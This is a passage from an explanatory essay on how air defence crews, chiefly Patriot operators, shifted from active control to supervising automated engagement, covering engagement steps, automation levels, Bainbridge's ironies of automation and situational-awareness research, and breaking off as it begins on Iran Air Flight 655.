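# Human operators in air defence systems: from active control to supervision

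## How an air defence engagement works and what the crew does

Air defence systems detect, track and shoot down aircraft, missiles and drones. People have always operated them, but the work has changed. A gunner in the Second World War was an active controller, who carried out or decided the steps of the engagement himself. He kept an enemy aircraft in his sights by hand and decided when to fire. A soldier in a modern missile battery practises supervisory control, in which the machine runs the process and a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. The soldier sits at a screen on which a computer has already found the target, labelled it and ranked it against others. In some settings, the computer will also launch the missile unless somebody stops it.

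Supervision has sometimes failed badly. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied cases in which air defence crews shot down three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and American Patriot missile batteries destroyed friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They concluded that human control had become effectively meaningless in some targeting decisions. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what the machine and the crew each do at every step of an engagement, and what information each has.

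Bode and Watts sort air defence systems into three types. Close-in weapon systems, such as the American Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, are the last line of defence for a warship or a base and reach around 15 kilometres. Area defence systems, such as Patriot, use surface-to-air missiles to protect a region, a military formation or a group of ships. Ballistic missile defence systems, such as THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), have the greatest range and altitude. They intercept missiles that coast towards their targets along an arc after the rocket motor has burned out. The types overlap. Patriot also engages shorter-range ballistic missiles, which its crews need to handle quite differently from its other targets.

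At least 89 states operated air defence systems, according to a count that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published in 2017 and that Bode and Watts use. Close-in systems are the most widespread type. One estimate, also from 2017, is that more than 45 states had about 2,000 shipborne systems between them.

### The battery and its crew

Patriot is a convenient example because the U.S. Army has published manuals for it and researchers have studied its crews. A battery has one radar, a control station, a power plant and several launchers, often eight. The Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) defines Patriot's mission as protecting against all types of airborne threat, from very low to high altitude.

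The crew fights the engagement from a control station away from the launchers. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes two positions there. The tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them. The tactical control assistant helps with target information and fires the missile. Bertuccelli took this division from a newspaper interview, so it is best read as an outline of the jobs, not a full list of duties. At battalion headquarters, a tactical director coordinates several control stations.

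In its field manual on air and missile defence operations, the U.S. Army (2020) divides the work of a control crew by function: managing the air battle and deciding on engagements, keeping the air picture clear, identifying objects, carrying out engagement decisions, and maintaining the networks. One person may cover several functions when little is happening. In heavy fighting, a single function may need more than one person, for instance one operator for ballistic missiles and another for aircraft.

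The crew members watch a display instead of the sky. In Bertuccelli's description, it shows friendly objects in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red, on a map of defended areas, weapon control zones and terrain that blocks the radar.

### From radar contact to identity

Suppose an aircraft is flying towards an airfield that a Patriot battery protects, and nobody has told the crew whose it is. The battery's radar covers a sector, not the full circle, so the battery detects the aircraft when it enters that sector, or learns of it earlier from another radar on the network. Detection establishes only that an object of possible military interest is there.

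The computer then links successive radar returns into a track, the system's record of one detected object, with its number, position, course and label. From this point the crew works with the track. It usually matches a real aircraft, but the record can contain errors, or there may be no object at all. Bertuccelli lists false targets, or "ghosting", among the problems of the Patriot display and notes that the console simulators did not train crews for them.

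The next step is classification, which means deciding whether the track is an aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile or drone. The computer does most of this from radar measurements of speed and flight path. A related task, which the Army calls discrimination, separates real objects from decoys. Classification determines which rules apply to the track. The Army generally considers ballistic missiles hostile, and bases its rules for them on their distinctive trajectory. An aircraft needs more scrutiny because friendly and enemy countries may fly the same type. So if the computer mislabels an aircraft as a missile, much of the checking meant to protect aircraft may not happen.

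Identification establishes whose aircraft a track represents. The main tool is IFF, identification friend or foe. The battery transmits a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should transmit the correct coded reply. The method dates from the early years of radar, when friendly and enemy aircraft appeared as identical blips on the screen. If the track is still unknown after the query, the crew, according to Bertuccelli, calls up its flight history and consults whatever outside sources are working, such as AWACS, the American airborne radar aircraft.

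A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is poor evidence of anything. An enemy aircraft will not give the right code, but neither will a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken, switched off or set to yesterday's code. An airliner carries no military code, but its civil transponder answers a civil query with a four-digit number that air traffic control assigns and the pilot sets. A battery with the right equipment can read this number, but it helps only if the crew queries in the right mode, matches the reply to the right track and can check the number against known flights.

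For this reason crews also identify aircraft by procedure. The Army distinguishes positive identification, which rests on observing the object itself (by eye, by IFF or by other electronic means), from procedural identification, which rests on where and how the object is flying. Planners set aside corridors for friendly aircraft and specify the height, heading and time at which to use them. A pilot who follows these instructions looks friendly, but loses that protection by straying from the corridor, perhaps because the aircraft is damaged. Bode and Watts describe a similar automated check, in which the computer compares a track's course and speed with approved engagement zones that planners have built from the flight paths of civil and friendly military aircraft. The reliability of this check depends on the quality of the flight data.

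The crew's hostile criteria are the conditions under which it may treat an object as an enemy. In the Army's examples, an aircraft may count as hostile if it begins to attack, appears to be in an attack posture, or fails to provide an appropriate friendly code. The last criterion makes a missing code a reason to shoot, even though the aircraft may not be an enemy. This may be sensible in a war where few civil aircraft are flying, but it accepts a greater risk of shooting down an aircraft that isn't hostile in order to reduce the risk of letting an enemy through.

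Patriot crews can set identification to manual or automatic separately from the firing setting. An operator may therefore decide whether to launch while relying on an identification the computer made.

### Ranking the threat and getting permission

Once the track is labelled, the system estimates what the aircraft is heading for and when it will arrive. According to *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, Patriot's software uses all the track data to determine which targets are hostile and threatening, sets the most effective order for engaging them, and shows the result to the operators. The next step is weapon assignment, which means choosing the unit, launcher and missile based on their location and capability. This choice has a deadline because intercepting the aircraft too close to the airfield may not prevent the attack.

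Whether the battery may shoot at all depends on its rules of engagement, the orders that state when and on whose authority a crew may fire. One part of them, the weapons control status, shows how much turns on the treatment of an unknown. The Army uses three:

- Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order from the proper authority.
- Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only at targets that meet the rules for a hostile identification.
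- Under weapons free, it may fire at anything that nobody has positively identified as friendly.

Whether the crew may fire on the silent, unidentified aircraft approaching the airfield depends on the weapons control status, even if the aircraft behaves the same way in each case. Under weapons hold, the crew may fire only if the aircraft attacks or a superior orders the shot. Under weapons tight, they may fire only if its silence is enough to classify it as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire unless it has been identified as a friend.

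The battery's officer usually cannot decide alone. In the American arrangement, the theatre commander approves the rules, and an area air defence commander, often the senior air force officer, controls the firing of everyone's air defences. Authority can pass down through regional and sector commanders to an Army battalion, battery or even a small team. The Army calls this series of commanders the kill chain. The highest headquarters able to manage the engagement normally keeps the power to assign an identity, so the battery sends its data up and receives an identity or an order back. Higher headquarters has a wider picture from other radars and flight plans, while the battery has its own radar return and whatever the network delivers, but neither necessarily has complete information.

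Permission to fire can depend on the target as well as the unit. The rules may let a battery engage ballistic missiles on its own authority but require a higher commander to approve engaging aircraft. Crews of short-range weapons often get authority in advance because a small drone or a rocket can arrive before a request travels up the chain of command. A team with the Avenger, a vehicle that carries short-range Stinger missiles, commonly identifies an aircraft by sight and fires under standing rules, while a Patriot crew facing an aircraft typically waits for an order by voice or data link.

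The Army also sets how closely a headquarters supervises its batteries. Under centralized control, a battery must request permission to engage each target. Under decentralized control, it engages on its own while the headquarters watches and intervenes only when necessary, for instance to stop it from firing at a friendly aircraft. If the battery loses all contact with higher command, it moves to "autonomous operations", and its commander takes full responsibility for firing within the existing rules and the last orders received. Everyone in the chain of command keeps the right of self-defence under all three arrangements.

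### Launch, guidance and assessment

If the order is to engage, either the assistant or the computer fires. The crew's options after launch depend on the missile. A Stinger guides itself. A Patriot missile needs support from the ground radar, and *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) notes that the operator can abort it in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, shows the abort option in his diagram of the decision cycle as the last point at which a person can change the outcome.

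There are several kinds of order to stop, with different effects. "Hold fire" is the emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, prevent missiles already in the air from reaching the target. "Cease fire" halts further shots at a target but lets missiles in flight continue. "Engage hold", which exists only for Patriot and THAAD, prevents the system from automatically engaging a specified track and also doesn't affect missiles in flight. If a missile is already in the air when an operator realises that the target is an airliner, only "hold fire" might keep the missile from reaching it.

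In the last step, assessment, the crew and the computer use the radar picture to assess whether the missile destroyed the target and whether to fire again. The method of fire determines how much chance the crew has to reconsider between missiles. In shoot-look-shoot, the battery fires once, checks the result and fires again only if necessary. In a salvo, it fires two or more missiles almost together, and in a ripple it fires them at set intervals. Salvo and ripple fire raise the chance of a hit, but they commit the later missiles before anyone has assessed the first.

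### What happens if the operator does nothing

The operating modes differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. In manual control, people perform most or all of the steps, so without their action no target is selected and no missile is launched. In semi-automatic mode, the system finds the target, ranks it and prepares the engagement, but fires only if the operator consents. In automatic mode, the system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless the operator stops it. Bertuccelli calls semi-automatic mode management by consent and automatic mode management by exception. Both modes can use the same radar, software and operator, but if the operator fails to act because they are distracted, confused or unsure, the system shoots the aircraft down only in automatic mode.

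Automatic mode still has limits. The crew has to switch it on, the engagement criteria restrict it, and it cannot fire from launchers that the crew has left on standby. In 2003, Patriot commanders kept launchers on standby to get a second look before firing. A system's ability to work automatically also does not show how its owners use it. A British minister told Parliament in 2014 that a human had to authorise weapons release even for Phalanx, which can run in automatic mode. Bode and Watts, who quote him, add that rules of engagement are opaque and change with the situation, so outsiders often cannot tell which mode a crew was using.

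A person is "in the loop" when he or she must approve each engagement, and "on the loop" when he or she watches and can stop one. Hawley uses the terms this way, treats "on the loop" as another name for supervisory control, and classes Patriot's semi-automatic mode as in the loop. Bode and Watts are less consistent. On their scale of five levels of control, a person who approves targets chosen by the computer is on the loop, but elsewhere in the same work they count approval of weapons release as in the loop. They also use "manual" for the mode that Hawley calls semi-automatic. They argue that when an engagement moves at machine speed, the requirement to approve can shrink in practice to a brief chance to veto.

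Writers also define "automation" and "autonomy" differently. For Hawley, automation is any use of machines in place of human observation, information processing, decision or effort, while an autonomous system controls its whole operation without human guidance or any possibility of intervention. Other writers call a system autonomous if it can do a particular task by itself, even with a supervisor present. Patriot can therefore be called an automated weapon in one text and a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" in another.

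## How the operator's job changed from control to supervision

Even in the Second World War, machines did part of an anti-aircraft gunner's work. The U.S. Navy's Mark 14 gunsight, which Bode and Watts describe, corrected for the distance an aircraft would fly before the shells arrived. The gunner still decided whether to fire, and the decision was usually simple. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a review of how automation affects air defence crews, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) write that gun crews fired at whatever threatened them or the area around them, and that commanders made little effort to coordinate fire between units.

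Missiles made the job more complicated. From the mid-1950s the U.S. Army had to stop long-range bombers carrying nuclear weapons, and missiles cost too much to fire in large numbers. For each bomber, the Army needed to pick the best-placed unit and have that unit fire one or two missiles. Crews also had to avoid hitting friendly fighters that might be chasing the same bombers.

The main American air defence missile systems before Patriot were the long-range Nike Hercules and the medium-range Hawk. A Nike Hercules crew chose a target on a radar screen and steered a second radar onto it. An analogue computer calculated where the missile should meet the aircraft, and an officer decided when to launch. A Hawk crew pointed a radar beam at its target and launched a missile that homed in on the reflection. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*,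 describes the operator's role in earlier weapons as manual control, in which people were mainly responsible for perceiving the situation, choosing a response and carrying it out.

Computers took over some engagement decisions at headquarters before they did so in the battery. By the end of the 1970s, the Army's Missile Minder command system could recommend which unit should engage which target, and its operators could let it generate the commands for an air battle automatically. In Patriot, this kind of decision-making software was part of the weapon itself.

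### Patriot's two modes

The Army designed Patriot to fight a Soviet-led air force that it expected to outnumber NATO's heavily. *Optimizing Operator Performance on Advanced Training Simulators* (Hawley, Howard and Martellaro, 1982) described the planned division of work between operators and computer two years before the first units received the system. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helped when an operator asked it to, but only the operators decided the order and timing of engagements. In automatic mode, the computer directed most of the engagement and followed the firing rules exactly. The Army expected automatic mode to perform better because people respond slowly, make errors and can process only a limited amount of information at once.

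Hawley, who was an air defence officer in the early 1970s, considers Patriot's semi-automatic mode only slightly more automated than Hawk. He sees its automatic mode as a sharp break with earlier systems.

| Task | Nike Hercules and Hawk | Patriot, semi-automatic | Patriot, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the target | Operators work the radars, with some automatic help | Computer | Computer |
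| Identifying it | Operators, using IFF and information from headquarters | Operators or computer, depending on a separate setting | Operators or computer, depending on a separate setting |
| Deciding what to engage first | Officers, later with advice from a headquarters computer | Operators, with the computer's advice | Computer |
| Launching | The crew launches on an officer's decision | The computer waits for an operator's approval | The computer launches unless an operator stops it |

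Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be Patriot's normal mode. Hawley worked on studies of the system from the late 1970s until it entered service in 1984, and the early results suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The Army decided that Patriot would run in semi-automatic mode unless specifically ordered otherwise, and that operators would take part in every launch decision. At the time, Hawley and colleagues attributed this to concern about hitting friendly aircraft and a general distrust of automated systems.

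### Safeguard and the Gulf War

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted the rules for automatic engagement from Safeguard, a system with a very different job. Safeguard was the first operational American system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles, and the United States deployed it briefly in the 1970s.

Safeguard's task was to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once someone authorised it to begin, its computer ran most of the battle. This was reasonable because very little else flies that high, and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot works lower, where airliners and friendly jets share the sky with enemy aircraft and missiles. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement rules "brittle" in that setting, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

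Automatic mode was also close to all-or-nothing. According to the U.S. Army's 1997 Patriot manual, the operator can override any automatic engagement decision, but Hawley complains that operators had few ways to influence those decisions before the computer made them.

Crews stopped following the early guidance during the 1991 Gulf War. Upgrades from 1988 had given Patriot a limited ability to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and the Army used it against Iraq's Scuds. Engaging a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each one, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley and colleagues counted the result as a success in 2005, while Hawley, writing alone in 2017, declined to discuss how well Patriot had performed. The Army left the war confident in automatic mode. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, which he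 attributes to classification and identification errors, but none ended in a shootdown.

Patriot had been able to fire automatically since 1984, but the Army became more willing to use this ability after 1991. It adopted automatic mode as its way of operating Patriot and reduced the crews' experience level and training. This arrangement was in place during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot destroyed two friendly aircraft.

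### Supervisory control and the ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea of supervisory control from a problem in space flight. A command from Earth can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so nobody on the ground can steer it moment by moment. Sheridan proposed that people on the ground set goals and a computer on board do the steering between messages.

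Sheridan defines supervisory controllers as people who continually programme a computer and receive information from it, while the computer acts on the outside world through its own sensors and machinery. Patriot fits this definition even though its crew sits near the radar. The operators give instructions to a computer instead of pointing the radar or steering the missile by hand, and they see the aircraft only as the computer displays it.

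Sheridan and his colleague Verplank also produced a scale of automation in 1978. In the version that Hawley and colleagues use, it has ten levels:

1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one action.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
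7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It does everything and takes no account of the person.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode belongs at level 5 of the scale and its automatic mode at level 6. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan explain that the operator must approve a launch in the first mode and has a chance to veto it in the second. They put the time for a veto at about 15 seconds and add that crews typically left Patriot in automatic mode. Moving up one level therefore changes the operator's job greatly, from deciding whether to launch to catching a mistake before time runs out.

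However, a single level can obscure differences between parts of a task. In the 1982 description of semi-automatic mode, the computer gave advice only on request, which is nearer to level 3 or 4 for choosing a target, but launching required approval, as at level 5. Sheridan and other researchers later addressed this by splitting a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A Patriot crew using automatic identification and semi-automatic firing has handed over much of the analysis but kept the final approval.

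Sheridan also distinguished sharing control, where the person and the computer handle different parts of the task at the same time, from trading control, where one takes over from the other. Hawley and colleagues class Patriot's switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode as trading control. The crew then has to know when to hand the engagement over to the computer and when to take it back, which is harder.

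### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the human part of a job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

She argues that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove him from the system. But he keeps the tasks that they could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit a person or to fit together, and the designers may have given little thought to helping him do them.

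The operator is usually left with two tasks, checking that the automatic system is working and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it isn't. Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot the target in both directions. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner.

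Operators' knowledge of a process also depends on practice. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they remember best what they use often. Classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. Automation therefore gives them less practice for a task that demands more skill than ordinary operation did.

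A computer takes over certain decisions because it can make them better than a person, using more information in less time. The person monitoring it therefore cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to identify the bad ones. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task".

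She adds that the damage may take years to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant often have skills from running it by hand, which their successors never learned. A system can therefore seem safe to supervise in its early years and become less safe as the older operators leave, even if the machine doesn't change.

How well this applies to air defence depends on what the operator has to do when taking over. A plant operator may have to steady a physical process by hand, whereas a Patriot operator mostly has to judge whether the computer has labelled a track correctly, and stop the engagement if it hasn't. Loss of judgement therefore matters more here than loss of manual skill. Hawk crews practised finding, following and identifying aircraft in peacetime, even though they did not shoot anything down. A crew that leaves those tasks to a computer gets less practice at them.

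Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since no one can simulate an unknown fault, she suggested that training teach general problem-solving rather than set responses. She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators get the least practice at intervening. After 1991 the Army instead reduced its operators' training.

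Her advice on very fast failures is harder to apply. If a failure develops within seconds, she wrote, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. An army cannot remove the threat of enemy ballistic missiles by refusing to use an imperfect automatic mode, and refusing may leave people on the ground without a defence.

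### The warnings about Patriot

Hawley reached similar conclusions about Patriot in 1992. He was working on a project for the air defence community at Fort Bliss in Texas, where the Army had its air defence school, and had been reading the research on automation. He tried to persuade the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode. When that failed, he wrote a paper making the case. It remained unpublished until 2005, when he published a revised version with Mares and Giammanco.

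That version applies Bainbridge's argument to air defence and adds several problems. An operator with less to do from moment to moment may have more indicators to watch, because an automated system has more components. Crew members talk to each other less, so they may coordinate badly when they suddenly need to. A mistake in setting up the system can have wider effects than a mistake with a single target. If the tasks left to the operator do not form a coherent job, he or she will struggle to form an accurate picture of how the system works. For these reasons, Hawley and colleagues argue, automation often increases the need for training.

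After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley gave the old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. According to Hawley, a technical specialist on the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. Hawley is describing how others received his own work. The published version also discusses the 2003 war and cites research from 2004, so readers cannot tell from it exactly what he wrote in 1992.

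Hawley's 1994 report, which the Army Research Institute published nine years before the war, is better evidence. Hawley gives Patriot as an example of the move from operator to supervisor. The two main dangers he warns of are that operators may lose track of the situation and that their skills may decay. The Army therefore had the central warning in print, but neither danger is specific to Patriot, so the Army could not have predicted the particular failure from the report, only the kind of failure to expect. Hawley also admitted that he had no ready solution. Supervisors seemed to need frequent and meaningful involvement in the process, and researchers did not know how to provide it without giving up some of the benefits of automation.

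### The catalogue of 28 systems

Patriot's history covers one system, mostly in one army. Bode and Watts looked for the same change in a catalogue of 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. The catalogue consists of eleven close-in systems, eleven area defence systems and six ballistic missile defence systems, with development histories going back to the 1970s.

The catalogue was meant to cover all three types and the countries that lead in developing autonomous weapons. It also includes Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which some campaigners considered unproblematic, and systems involved in shooting down airliners. This selection gives the catalogue a wide range but cannot show how common a problem is among air defence systems in general.

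For each system, Bode and Watts recorded its history, upgrades, targets and automatic functions. Where they could find figures, they added its response time and the number of targets it can track or engage at once. They use these as indirect measures of human control, since a person has less chance to judge each target when the system is faster and handles more of them. The measures are rough because a system's speed doesn't determine whether it waits for a person's approval.

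The information came from manufacturers, defence ministries, research institutes, the press and existing databases. Bode and Watts acknowledge its weaknesses. Many technical details are secret, and manufacturers may overstate or understate what their products do and are unlikely to publicise failed tests. "Autonomous" can mean that a system selects its own targets, or only that a battery can fight without the rest of the network. Because rules of engagement are opaque, the catalogue may also list automatic modes that crews seldom use. Bode and Watts left out Russia's A-135 missile defence system because they found almost nothing on its automation, and they describe the other entries as indicative, not definite.

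The catalogue does show that automatic firing is old and widespread. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in 1967, navies saw that their defences reacted too slowly, and several close-in systems with automatic modes entered service around 1980. Manufacturers have kept improving them. A recent upgrade to Goalkeeper, a rapid-firing naval gun made by Thales, reportedly used new algorithms to detect targets and switch between them faster.

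Bode and Watts argue that such upgrades each look modest but together leave the operator with a job that is very small and extremely difficult. As more states use these systems, people come to regard that job as normal. Bode and Watts call this a norm, a shared understanding of what is appropriate, and say it has developed without governments openly debating it.

There is some evidence that people have accepted a smaller human role. In 2019 the director of the U.S. Missile Defense Agency said that the speed of modern threats left "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote that Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to remain under meaningful human control, partly because a person could override them. But a catalogue of equipment cannot show that the upgrades caused this acceptance, because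 faster missiles could explain both. To find out, researchers would need evidence of how officers and officials made their decisions, such as interviews or internal orders.

Patriot only partly fits the idea of gradual change. It had an automatic mode from the start, and a single war made that mode normal. The change was also partly reversible. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to engage on their own, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

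### Whether supervision is passive

Bode and Watts describe the overall change as a move from "active control to passive supervision". "Passive" is accurate for some supervisors but leaves out much of what supervision involves. Sheridan lists five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the results. Only monitoring could look passive, and Hawley points out that even monitoring takes hard mental work.

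Supervisors exercise much of their control before an engagement. People choose Patriot's operating mode, decide whether identification will be manual or automatic, and draw the zones and corridors against which the system compares each track. Officers on American warships with the Aegis combat system can enter firing doctrine in advance. The doctrine sets conditions, such as a track's speed, height, range and identity, and specifies what the system should do when a track meets them. Depending on the doctrine, Aegis alerts the crew or engages the target automatically. An officer who enters a narrow rule has made a real decision about every track that later meets it, perhaps hours before any of them appears.

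This control has often moved to other people, who exercise it earlier. The wartime gunner aimed and fired his own weapon. With Patriot, engineers write the classification software, planners define the zones and commanders set the rules of engagement, and the operator at the console works with the results. The organisation as a whole may exercise a great deal of control while the operator does little except watch.

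Experience affects how much of the job an operator does. Hawley and colleagues suggest that supervisors should learn first to monitor and intervene, then to instruct the computer, and finally to plan, with practical work between these stages over a whole career. But Hawley reports that Patriot operators do not stay in hands-on jobs long enough to become truly proficient, so many probably never get far beyond monitoring. "Passive" therefore describes a junior operator in automatic mode better than it does an experienced officer who helps to set up the system.

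Bode and Watts recognise that people exercise some control in advance by setting the parameters, but they question whether this is sufficient. They give more weight to control at the moment of use, because the parameters can have unexpected effects in a real engagement.

Newer command systems give operators more radars and weapons to supervise. The U.S. Army's Integrated Battle Command System, which the United States and Poland had both brought into service by 2025, links radars and launchers that used to work as separate batteries. A crew can engage a target that another unit's radar is tracking, so it has more information and weapons available than a Patriot crew had in 2003, but it also relies on software to combine reports from several radars into one track. How much the operator decides depends on which firing modes crews use and under what orders, but public descriptions of the system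 give much less detail about these than about how the equipment is connected.

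## Situational awareness: why watching is harder than doing

To approve a launch or decide whether to stop one, a crew has to know what is in the sky, often within seconds. Researchers call this knowledge situational awareness. Hawley and colleagues use the definition of Mica Endsley, an American engineer who has studied the subject since the 1980s. She divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

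Awareness can fail at any level. In the earlier example of the unidentified aircraft approaching the airfield, perception fails if the operator is busy with another track and does not notice that the aircraft has started to answer IFF queries. Comprehension fails if the operator notices the reply, the low speed and the unsteady course, but does not realise that together they suggest a damaged friendly aircraft coming home. Projection fails if the operator recognises the damaged aircraft but does not anticipate its path, and is surprised a minute later when it drifts out of its corridor and meets the criteria for automatic engagement.

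Operators can have data on their screens without being aware of it. Researchers often measure awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens, and asking operators where each aircraft is, what it is doing and what it will do next. Operators who cannot answer were not aware of the situation, even if the display showed the answers a moment earlier.

Situational awareness also differs from functional understanding, or knowing how the system reaches its targeting decisions and where it tends to fail. Bode and Watts list the two as separate conditions for meaningful human control. An operator may know that the software sometimes mistakes aircraft for missiles but not notice that it has just done so. Another may follow every track closely without knowing that the software can mislabel them.

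Some researchers distrust the concept of situational awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that explanations that rely on it can become circular. If investigators say that a crew missed an aircraft because the crew lost situational awareness, and their only evidence for the loss is the missed aircraft, they have explained nothing. A useful explanation has to identify what the crew failed to perceive, understand or foresee, and why.

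### Long watches

Watching is harder than doing partly because attention declines when very little happens. During the Second World War, British airmen searched for submarines by radar, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long an operator could watch a screen before missing too much. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, designed a test to find out and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948).

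Participants sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in one-second steps. About 12 times every half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Most of the decline therefore came early, well within the length of an ordinary military watch. Performance declined much less when people alternated half-hours of watching and rest.

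The experiment is good evidence that attention declines during monotonous monitoring, but armies cannot use it to estimate how many aircraft their crews will miss. A double jump was over in a second, whereas a track normally stays on the display, and air defence systems have alerts to draw attention to it. Operators also have other tasks and know that lives depend on their work. However, genuine attacks are far rarer than Mackworth's signals, so a crew may watch for weeks without seeing one. Psychologists still disagree about whether attention declines mainly because of boredom or because of the mental effort of sustaining it.

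### Out of the loop

People can also lose awareness while they are alert and looking at the right screen. Those who have been monitoring a process intervene more slowly and less well than those who have been running it, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley, in slides from 2000, divides the problem into detecting that the system has failed and then working out what state it is in.

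Endsley and Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants chose routes in a simulated car navigation task, with help from an expert system, a program that evaluated the options. The five conditions ranged from no help, through advice that participants could accept or reject, to full automation. The expert system then failed, and participants had to choose routes themselves.

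In a study by Endsley and Kiris, participants who had lower situational awareness under automation took longer to make decisions after the automation failed. They could still report the basic facts but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant for the task, so their comprehension suffered more than their perception. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information.

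An air defence operator in automatic mode may likewise look attentive, and even answer simple questions correctly, without having worked out what each track is. But the participants were choosing a car route, which is very different from identifying an aircraft. They had no military training and were in no danger, and automation mainly slowed their decisions rather than making them wrong. A delay of several seconds could use up much of the time a Patriot operator has to veto a launch, but would hardly matter if the operator had minutes to decide.

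Later experiments showed that the effect depends on which part of a task is automated, and that more automation does not always reduce awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a simulated control task at different levels of automation. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. However, participants had higher awareness and less work when the computer chose between options.

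*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but operators were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. Patriot's software already helps operators choose an action in semi-automatic mode, where it recommends which target to engage first. Requiring an operator's approval may therefore not be enough to keep the operator aware of the situation.

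These 18 experiments are a small base for a general rule. They used different tasks, and some experiments did not measure every outcome. The analysis also relied on whether each result was statistically significant, which is a poor guide to how large the effects were.

Newer results are mixed. In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2020), Tatasciore and colleagues had students track the positions and behaviour of ships from a simulated submarine, a task closer to air defence. One form of automation gathered and analysed information, and a stronger form also recommended decisions. The weaker form reduced awareness compared with no automation, but the stronger form did not reduce it further. Participants also coped when the stronger form began giving wrong advice. These results contradict the idea that awareness drops sharply once the computer starts recommending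 actions.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator and did not find the expected trade-off either. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested their claim. The disagreement matters because professionals may have ways of staying aware that students lack.

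However, professional skill does not remove the problem altogether. In *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (2001), Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers were worse at detecting aircraft on conflicting courses when they only monitored traffic than when they directed it. This is probably the closest of these comparisons to an air defence crew's change of role, although civil controllers deal with cooperative aircraft that file flight plans and answer the radio.

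The experiments suggest that monitoring often leaves people less ready to intervene, but how much less depends on the task, the form of automation and the operators. None of the experiments measured a crew in combat, where people may have plenty to do and still misunderstand the situation.

### The last seven minutes of Iran Air Flight 655

This happened on 3 July 1988 aboard USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system and of the same class as USS *Gettysburg*, which mistakenly shot down an American fighter in 2024. *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard.

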